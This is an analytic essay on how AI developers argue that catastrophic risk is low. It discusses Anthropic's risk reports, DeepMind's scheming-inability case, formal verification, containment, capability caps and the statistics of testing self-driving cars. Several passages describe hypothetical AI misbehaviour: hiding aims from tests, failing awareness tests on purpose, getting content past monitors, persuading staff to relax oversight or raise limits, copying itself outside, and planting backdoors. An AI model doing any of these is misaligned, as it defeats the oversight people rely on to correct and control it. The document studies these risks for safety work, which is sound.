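- It had limited ability to reason without leaving visible traces and to carry out long tasks.

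The first claim rests on continuity with Anthropic's earlier models, which had handled a large volume of work, some of it high-stakes. If any of them had consistently pursued a harmful goal, Anthropic would have expected warning signs, and it saw none that pointed to such a goal. A new model produced in much the same way is probably similar. But the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier ones, so in April Anthropic gave this argument less weight.

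Anthropic also looked for causes of misalignment. Training might directly reward a harmful behaviour, or reward a milder one that grows into something worse. It expected both kinds of reward to leave signs in the training data or task design. A model might also keep bad habits from its initial training on text, or draw the wrong lesson from data whose individual items look harmless. These causes would be harder to detect, but Anthropic saw no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be strategic or consistent across situations. The remaining possibility was that a model deliberately deceives its trainers and produces harmless-looking data.

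An analysis of causes is still a list, but each entry covers many pathways. If training doesn't reward the pursuit of power, for example, every plan that depends on such a motive becomes less likely. Anthropic therefore checked whether its training tasks rewarded the model for pursuing goals that reached far into the outside world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No task rated highly on these criteria, and people who inspected the highest-rated ones found nothing that worried them.

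Deliberate deception is harder to deal with because it affects the evidence itself. Suppose that somebody starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a harmful aim, and that tests and ordinary use would reveal such an aim 95% of the time. If a model without a harmful aim always passes, the suspicion after a clean result is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

If the model is so good at hiding its aims that the same checks would reveal a harmful one only 10% of the time, the clean result lowers the probability of a harmful aim only from 10% to about 9%. If there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its aims this well, the clean result lowers the probability to about 1%, and nearly half of that 1% comes from the case in which it can.

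Claim 1 in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to supervise them. The company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and listed that possibility among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less likely to be true. He also points out that most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

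### Adding up the parts

The August report contains the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic first separated harm through the eight covered pathways from harm outside them and from engineered harm, then divided the covered harm by the kind of misalignment that would cause it.

Misalignment counts as known if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the product of three quantities:

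probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic did not put numbers on these quantities. It made a verbal claim about each kind instead.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Whether people would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
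| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The second row needs the strongest claim about likelihood, as some invented figures show. Suppose known misalignment is certain to occur, with a harm of 0.5 on some scale, and safeguards fail to prevent a tenth of that harm. Its expected harm is 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment has a probability of 0.5% and a harm of 100, and safeguards fail to prevent half of that harm. Its expected harm is 0.005 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.25, five times as much, even though it is 200 times less likely. Anthropic did not claim that the harm in this second case would be small, and was only mildly hopeful about preventing it, so its argument here depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is probably absent.

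Mowshowitz accepts that claim within Anthropic's framework but is more worried about the third row. The trigger for a context-dependent failure might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal. Such misalignment would be narrow by Anthropic's definition but might be as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

All six claims concern the part of the risk that the list covers. For the rest, Anthropic relied on Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". In the February and April reports, it had spent about a page each on other pathways. This time it made the assumption that the list was good enough a numbered step in the argument and defended it over about two pages. It argued that it had thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways covered the possibilities it could find, and that for each pathway it had reasons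 to expect either that there would be no attempt or that people would stop one. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because he thinks defences designed around eight known pathways are weak evidence about others.

Claim 8 dealt with engineered misalignment, in which someone plants a hidden flaw in a capable model. Anthropic called the risk low because the person would have to avoid detection, and it thought few people would have a motive to plant a flaw that led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz replied that a person could plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause something much worse.

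Anthropic spent about 36 pages on the first six claims and about two on the individual pathways, down from about ten in February. General evidence had become the main support for the conclusion. A defender of the pathway-by-pathway approach can welcome this change, because general evidence is the most likely to apply to a pathway that isn't on the list.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of its eight priority pathways. Read literally, Claim 3 is therefore that the models probably don't have pervasive misalignment that could contribute to any of those eight. The evidence may well support a wider conclusion, since a test that finds no persistent scheming is informative about many kinds of schemes. But the claim covers only the listed pathways, and Anthropic needs Claim 7 to extend it beyond them.

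### Why "very low" became "low"

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating in August. It had not added a pathway since February. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but that it had chosen the higher one because it had become less certain.

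This was a sensible use of a list. The incidents did not fit neatly into the report because cyberattacks are not one of its main categories of catastrophic risk. A company that calculated its rating mechanically from eight pathways might have left it unchanged. Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about how far to trust its own reasoning, and that trust affects its assessment of every pathway, including those it had not named.

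But without a strict boundary between the two ratings, a reader can't retrace the judgement behind the change. Mowshowitz also argues that the individual risks did not support the lower overall rating. A sum cannot be smaller than its largest part, so because Anthropic had called the risk from engineered misalignment low, the total had to be at least low. He would be inclined to call the risk medium.

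### What people can do with a named pathway

Whether or not a list of scenarios can bound the total risk, it gives people specific problems to work on. Engineers can build and test a safeguard against model theft, and critics can say which step of the argument for that safeguard fails.

Mowshowitz's own criticism depends on judging each pathway separately. On the third pathway, backdoors for later models, Anthropic said it believed protection should be possible and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. He asked the company to specify when this would be required and what it would involve, and to commit itself in advance. On the fifth pathway, he was not persuaded that developers could reliably stop future models from copying themselves to outside systems. Anthropic can answer both points with evidence or by changing its plans.

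METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly reviewed another part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict, and expected Anthropic to revise the published text. Outsiders could not have discovered this reliance on the survey if Anthropic had published only an overall rating.

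Such checks are limited by the reviewers' access, because reviewers who see only a developer's own account can test its reasoning better than its facts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work for METR on the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

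METR had more information in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. That report makes the same four general claims as the broader February report. METR read an unredacted version, and it also used preliminary results from its own unreleased tests and its measurements of the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability.

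METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that low risk across the eight pathways indicates low risk overall. But it thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limits of the model's capabilities and relied too heavily on alignment tests that the model might recognise as tests. Both objections are to the general claims, so they weaken the case for unlisted pathways as well as listed ones.

METR also based its agreement partly on the weeks in which people had used Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident. This evidence doesn't depend on a list of scenarios, since users would notice a dramatic failure whether or not anyone had predicted it. But it is most useful for harm that appears quickly and in public, and several of the eight pathways would not produce such harm. If a model had tampered with its successors' training data or slightly weakened a year of safety research, the first weeks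 of deployment could still look normal.

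## Safety arguments that do not depend on listing pathways

The weeks of ordinary use that reassured METR were evidence about every pathway at once, but only about harm that people would notice. Some other safety arguments that don't list pathways are meant to rule out hidden harm too. They are based on what a system can't do, mathematical proof, the ways things could go well, society's ability to recover, or a limit on how capable AI becomes.

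### Showing that a system lacks an ability

An inability argument rests on an AI system lacking an ability that every route to some harm requires. If the system does lack it, it can't cause that harm by any route, including those nobody has thought of.

Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in May 2025 and applied it to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

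1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to know its own circumstances and make use of that knowledge.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two.

It follows that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests. Under the first premise, both abilities are necessary, so showing that the model lacked either one would be enough.

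In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and admitting many possible defeaters (reasons a step might fail). But they thought stealth or situational awareness alone might be enough for severe harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness could find the information it needed in its instructions. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax oversight, or act openly if people approved of what it was doing.

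If this objection is right, the tests rule out much less risk. Suppose they leave a 5% chance that a model has the stealth and, independently, a 20% chance that it has the awareness. If severe harm requires both, the chance that the model is capable of it is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If either is enough, the chance is 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 24%. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that both abilities are absent.

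DeepMind had also assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers' best counterexample was the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although nobody had hidden anything. They also cited Knight Capital, but its loss of more than $460 million was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both events show that one change made through a privileged channel can do great damage before anyone reacts, but they were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could get away with the same thing.

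The tests were narrow, given how many there were. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it needed to edit a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests very informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the skills tested, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use, where a model also has memory, tools and instructions. It could gain situational awareness gradually through its memory, and software that links many steps could hide a plan because each step looks harmless on its own. A model with enough situational awareness might also fail a test of it on purpose.

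An inability argument replaces the list of pathways with a much shorter list of necessary abilities. If a model lacks just one of them, that can rule out many pathways. But someone has to show that every pathway requires the listed abilities, and the natural way to check is to look for one that doesn't. The reviewers did this, and in one of their scenarios a safety researcher tests a model in a supposedly isolated environment but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access. The model would need skill in cybersecurity and long-range planning to do serious harm, but stealth and situational awareness would be helpful rather than necessary. DeepMind itself had acknowledged that hacking or coding skill beyond human comprehension might let a model cause harm without alerting its overseers.

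Inability arguments are most convincing for weak systems, which lack abilities so basic that hardly anyone would dispute the need for them. The arguments also hold only for a limited time. DeepMind limited its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, and the reviewers noted that developers are actively building many of these abilities because a model that plans well and understands its surroundings is more useful.

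### Proving safety within a model of the world

Even thorough tests can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its public release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) cite this episode in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and argue that dangerous systems need the kind of theory that made bridges safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

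One proposed method has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 80°C. According to the world model, the heater at full power can bring the tank to 70°C at most. The verifier can then prove that no sequence of commands will heat the tank to 80°C, so engineers don't have to list the dangerous sequences. But if the world model omits fires, a fire next door could overheat the tank even though the proof is correct.

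Critics focus on this gap between the model and the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance mission to Mars as an example. Engineers could guarantee that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which would bring back the list of pathways. He also criticized a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

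Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the safety specification, but it need not describe everything in the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains the difference using two terms from logic. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if every truth follows from it. Safety requires only soundness. For example, "The room will stay below 50°C" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Human behaviour is too complicated to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

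This improves on a list of scenarios because a broad limit can cover causes that nobody has named. If the room never exceeds 50°C, the proof holds whether the heat comes from a summer afternoon or a broken fan. However, someone must still justify the limit, and the fire would exceed it. Engineers can allow for more possibilities as a precaution, but if they allow for too many, they can't prove anything useful. For example, an AI system that gives medical advice could never pass if the world model allowed for every possible patient response.

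Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each of *n* steps, a system proved safe within the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With one step per hour for a year, *n* is 8,760. If *ε* is one in a million, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.9%. Bringing it below 0.1% would require an *ε* of about one in nine million. Because *ε* includes anything the modellers failed to imagine, the bound still depends on an estimate of unlisted risk that the proof can't provide.

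One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply seems inadequate, because a verifier has to be right about every plan the system might choose, while a system planning a catastrophe has to be right about only one. They also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a written model to unspoken assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

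Monitoring can catch some errors in the world model. A monitor could compare the tank's temperature with the world model's predictions and switch off the heater if they diverged, whatever the cause. Operators could also renew a system's permission to run at short intervals, so that each proof would have to cover only a short time. Both measures require a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it.

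Later work has often had narrower aims. Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025) described a move from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to a wider set of mathematical tools, including some for checking software and hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA now describes cybersecurity as the main application and attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI. Software suits this method well because engineers wrote most of what the model has to describe. For less orderly settings, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of AI systems that learn their own world models and detect and correct deviations from what people specified. After surveying 163 works, Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that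 good predictions are not enough, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

### Listing the ways to be safe

A list of failures can also be turned round. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive the development of AI:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
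- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Some do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of this is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

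| | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Strong optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that humanity is destroyed | about 66% | 6.25% | 0.01% |

Omitting a survival story from this list makes the estimate of risk too high, whereas omitting a danger from a list of dangers makes it too low. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other survival stories. If the moderate optimist discovered a fifth, with a 20% chance of success when the other four fail, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. The original estimate would have been too high, but it would still hold as an upper bound. Soares's list of things that must go right doesn't have this advantage, because he treats them as jointly necessary, and forgetting one would make survival look too likely.

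The result is an upper limit on the risk only if the probabilities given to the four stories are not too optimistic, and judging them requires a list of ways each story could fail. For oversight, Cappelen and colleagues point out that the human in charge might miss something or the shutdown switch might not work. Small risks also accumulate over the thousands of years they consider. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. They conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. To bring the risk down to 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the first two stories succeeds would still need to be 75% confident that one of the other two would succeed if those failed.

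Computer security offers a more practical version of the same idea. Engineers can block every network connection except those they have approved, instead of listing the forbidden ones. This also stops attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose an office lets an AI system pay only 40 approved suppliers, with at most 20 payments a day of up to £500 each. Whatever the system tries, it can't pay out more than £10,000 a day through that channel, so the office has bounded its loss there without having to list kinds of fraud.

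*Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to make such a limit rigorous for AI agents. Every action with an outside effect must pass through a software boundary that checks it against formal rules, and a proof shows that the boundary enforces them. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's aims, provided the agent has no way around the boundary. It does not cover leaks through hardware or timing. It also does not cover deception or manipulation, because the boundary checks the form of an action, not the meaning of its words. In the office example, the system could stay within its limits and write a persuasive message asking the manager to raise them.

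This method lists permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. People can complete such a list because they decide what goes on it, but they can't so easily list everything the permitted actions could cause, alone or in combination. The method therefore works best for systems with a narrow job. Companies want general-purpose assistants that can write code, browse the web and advise people, and a list that permits all of this rules out much less.

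### Preparing for damage whatever its cause

Some people would put less effort into predicting failures and more into surviving them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help society recover across many possible futures. They argue that experts disagree so deeply about which dangers from AI are real that it is unwise to choose policies that help only if one forecast is right.

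A hospital with its own generators and paper copies of prescriptions can keep treating patients after a storm, a cyberattack or a software fault that nobody predicted. If these preparations halve the harm from every power cut, they also halve the harm from power cuts whose causes nobody listed. A filter against one known computer virus can't do this. The hospital still needs to list what patients depend on, such as electricity and medical records, but that list is shorter and changes more slowly than a list of everything that could interrupt them. The preparations can still fail for reasons nobody considered, such as a flood that reaches the generators in the basement.

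Resilience mainly limits how bad an event becomes, not how likely it is, so it offers little protection against an event that leaves nobody able to recover. If recoverable disasters accounted for 20% of the expected harm from AI, perfect recovery from all of them would still leave the 80% that comes from unrecoverable ones. Resilience will be much more attractive to people who think AI can't cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, but they need a separate argument for that belief.

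Recovery also gives people a chance to learn, which matters to those who expect smaller accidents before a large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss whether accidents could persuade governments to ban dangerous AI research. Small accidents are likely but would persuade few people. Persuading more people would take a larger, less likely accident, and the largest would leave nobody to act on the lesson. The accident would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on a detail that engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars have not been banned even though crashes kill more than a million people a year.

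In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They recommend preparing to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for restrictions, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since the harm is real and a ban might not follow. A society that recovers from each accident without changing anything may be no safer from the next, more capable system.

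### Limiting how capable AI becomes

If the danger comes from AI systems that far surpass people, developers could also avoid it by not building such systems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman wanted the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring had become harder as models improved.

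A limit of this kind would directly address the critics' arguments about takeover. The critics predict that an AI system would win a contest with moves its opponents did not foresee, and this prediction depends on a large gap in ability between the two sides. The limit would keep that gap small without anyone having to foresee the moves.

To enforce a cap, people need a way to measure ability. OpenAI favoured perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

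(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

The proposal built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he acknowledged weaknesses in the proposed measure, including that its figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 125, the first has a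 perplexity of 10 and the second about 6.3, although the second predicts the passage no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on which texts to use. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from the company's internal code.

Pachocki also conceded that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is the more serious problem for a cap, because a developer could make a model far more capable by having it reason for longer while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

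A cap on perplexity might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

OpenAI's "other evaluations" could fill some of these gaps, but they would measure only a list of abilities, and any ability not on the list could grow unchecked. A cap on each model also does not limit the number of copies. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems need not be superintelligent to threaten humanity if millions of them, each about as able as a person, run much of the economy and control weapons.

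## Rare situations and the testing of self-driving cars

The first disagreement between critics and defenders of lists is a factual one about how much of the danger lies in situations too rare to turn up in testing. Engineers who build self-driving cars have measured this better than anyone in AI safety, because they can count miles and crashes. Their data show that waiting for rare dangers to occur is a slow way to learn about them, even when nothing is deliberately concealing them.

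### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to test a car is to drive it and count the failures. This requires no list of hazards, since every crash is counted, whatever its cause. But a car that fails rarely may complete the test without a failure.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in a single trial. If trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

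(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an inspector tests 600 smoke alarms and they all work, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/600, or one in 200. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars at RAND, an American research organisation. They treated each mile as a trial. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their makers would need

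3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode by 2015.

The required mileage grows if anyone dies during the test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, started from a human record of one death per 85 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars match that record would take 255 million test miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. Showing that they are safer than human drivers would take even more. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion.

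Common failures are much easier to measure. Driving only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show, with the same confidence, that the cars match the human rate of such injuries. So a test can quickly give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare and severe ones.

A larger fleet collects miles faster. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But a fleet that large would already be sharing the road with the public, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately before then. Six weeks of driving in summer would also provide no evidence about how the cars handle snow.

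The calculation also assumes that the car and the way it is used stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), made this point while accepting Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. Developers update their software frequently, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that developers who rely on road testing alone should therefore start counting from zero after every repair.

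The result still matters in arguments about robotaxis. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) cited it as a reason to look for measures of safety other than direct comparisons with human drivers.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

Developers don't only count failures, of course. They also repair them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, asked how much this helps. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles:

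- One car has 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles.
- The other has 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles.

Engineers drive each car for a billion miles and repair every fault they find. One formula gives the result for both. Suppose there are *K* kinds of surprise, each occurring at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance that a particular kind fails to appear in *T* miles is exp(−*rT*). If engineers permanently repair each kind the first time they see it, the expected rate that remains is

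*K* × *r* × exp(−*rT*)

For the car with 100 kinds, *rT* is 10, so the remaining rate is one millionth of exp(−10), or about one surprise per 22 billion miles. For the car with 100,000 kinds, *rT* is 0.01 and exp(−0.01) is about 0.99, so that car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

| Miles of testing and repair | Miles per surprise, 100 kinds | Miles per surprise, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
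| None | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | almost certainly no surprises left | 2.7 million |

The engineers working on the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise would have repaired about 995 faults, roughly ten times as many as the engineers working on the other car, but made their car barely any safer. A long list of repairs is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the rate at which new surprises appear is better evidence. After 100 million miles, that rate would have fallen hardly at all in the car with 100,000 kinds and by almost two thirds in the other.

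Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, not to describe a real car. He put a question mark in the title of his slide about the real world, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In a summary of his argument from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing failures as they occurred. He concluded that cars would need some way to detect surprises.

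Engineers can get an upper limit without knowing how rare each surprise is. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked this out for software faults. A very common fault soon shows itself, and a very rare one does little harm, so the worst fault to have left after time *T* is one in between. The quantity *r* × exp(−*rT*) is largest when *r* = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(*eT*), with *e* about 2.718. For *N* faults, the remaining rate is therefore at most

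*N* / (*eT*)

After a billion miles, this bound guarantees at least 27 million miles per surprise for a car with 100 kinds of surprise. For a car with 100,000 kinds, it guarantees only 27,000 miles, far worse than the car's actual record. The engineers also have to know *N*, which includes the faults nobody has found. Bishop and Bloomfield note that if a program contained infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and repair would leave its failure rate unchanged.

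### When some surprises are much rarer than others

In both of Koopman's cars, every kind of surprise is equally common. On a real road, rain is more common than a flood, and a flood is more common than a stop sign that tells drivers to give way to fighter jets. (Koopman has seen such signs at naval air stations.) Number the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and let kind *i* occur at a rate of

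*r*ᵢ = *c* / *i*^(1+*α*)

Here *c* sets the overall level and *α*, which must be above zero, determines how quickly the rates fall. This pattern is a power law, and word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow one. Rare kinds account for a larger share of all surprises when *α* is smaller.

After *T* miles, engineers will probably have met the kinds that occur much more often than once in *T* miles, but not those that occur much less often. The boundary is near kind number *m* = (*cT*)^(1/(1+*α*)), whose rate is 1/*T*. Adding up the rates beyond it gives roughly (*c*/*α*) × *m*^(−*α*), so the remaining rate is proportional to

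*T*^(−*α*/(1+*α*))

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same exponent for a simple program that remembers every example it has seen and fails on anything new. If *α* is 0.25, the exponent is −0.2, and halving the rate of new surprises takes 2⁵, or 32, times as many miles. A car that met a new surprise every 10,000 miles after a million miles of testing would need 32 million miles to reach one every 20,000, and 100 billion to reach one every 100,000.

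The power law for road surprises is only an assumption. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. Under that distribution, repairs could reduce the overall failure rate faster in the long run than under a power law. Without data on how often each kind of surprise occurs, engineers can't simply extend a curve from the common kinds to the rare ones.

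### How much one repair can fix

Hutter's program only memorises, whereas a person who has learned to stop for a parked fire engine doesn't need a separate lesson about ambulances. If a self-driving car could generalise as people do, one fix would prepare it for many kinds of unexpected situation, including kinds nobody had encountered.

Koopman's example would change if each repair fixed 1,000 related kinds of situation. The 100,000 kinds would then form 100 groups, and some member of each group would turn up once per 100 million miles. The car facing 100,000 kinds would improve as fast as the other car. So the number of separate causes matters more than the number of situations. Anthropic's defence of its eight pathways likewise depends on most routes to catastrophe sharing a few causes and obstacles.

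Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, compared the two kinds of repair mathematically. In their model, an AI system fails in *M* situations, and one situation comes up at random in each round. Developers who repair only the situation in front of them, and succeed with probability *p*, need on average

(*M* / *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*)

rounds to repair them all. The sum in brackets appears because the last few faults take longest to find, just as a child collecting picture cards waits longest for the last few. With 1,000 situations and a 50% success rate, the developers need about 15,000 rounds. If the situations form 100 groups of ten, and the developers try to repair a whole group at once, *M* becomes 100. Even if they succeed only 25% of the time, they need about 2,100 rounds.

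The advantage disappears if the situations have little in common. Developers also have to identify the shared cause correctly, and Chang and colleagues list several unsolved problems in doing so. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives some reason for hope, because it describes an artificial task built from hidden rules in which a neural network's error falls steeply once the network has seen enough examples to infer them. But Koopman points out that retraining a car on a known problem doesn't always work, as when a school district tried and failed to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses.

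### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argued that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous moments, not the shape of the distribution's tail. These moments are rare on any reasonable assumption, and that alone makes it hard for a car to learn from them.

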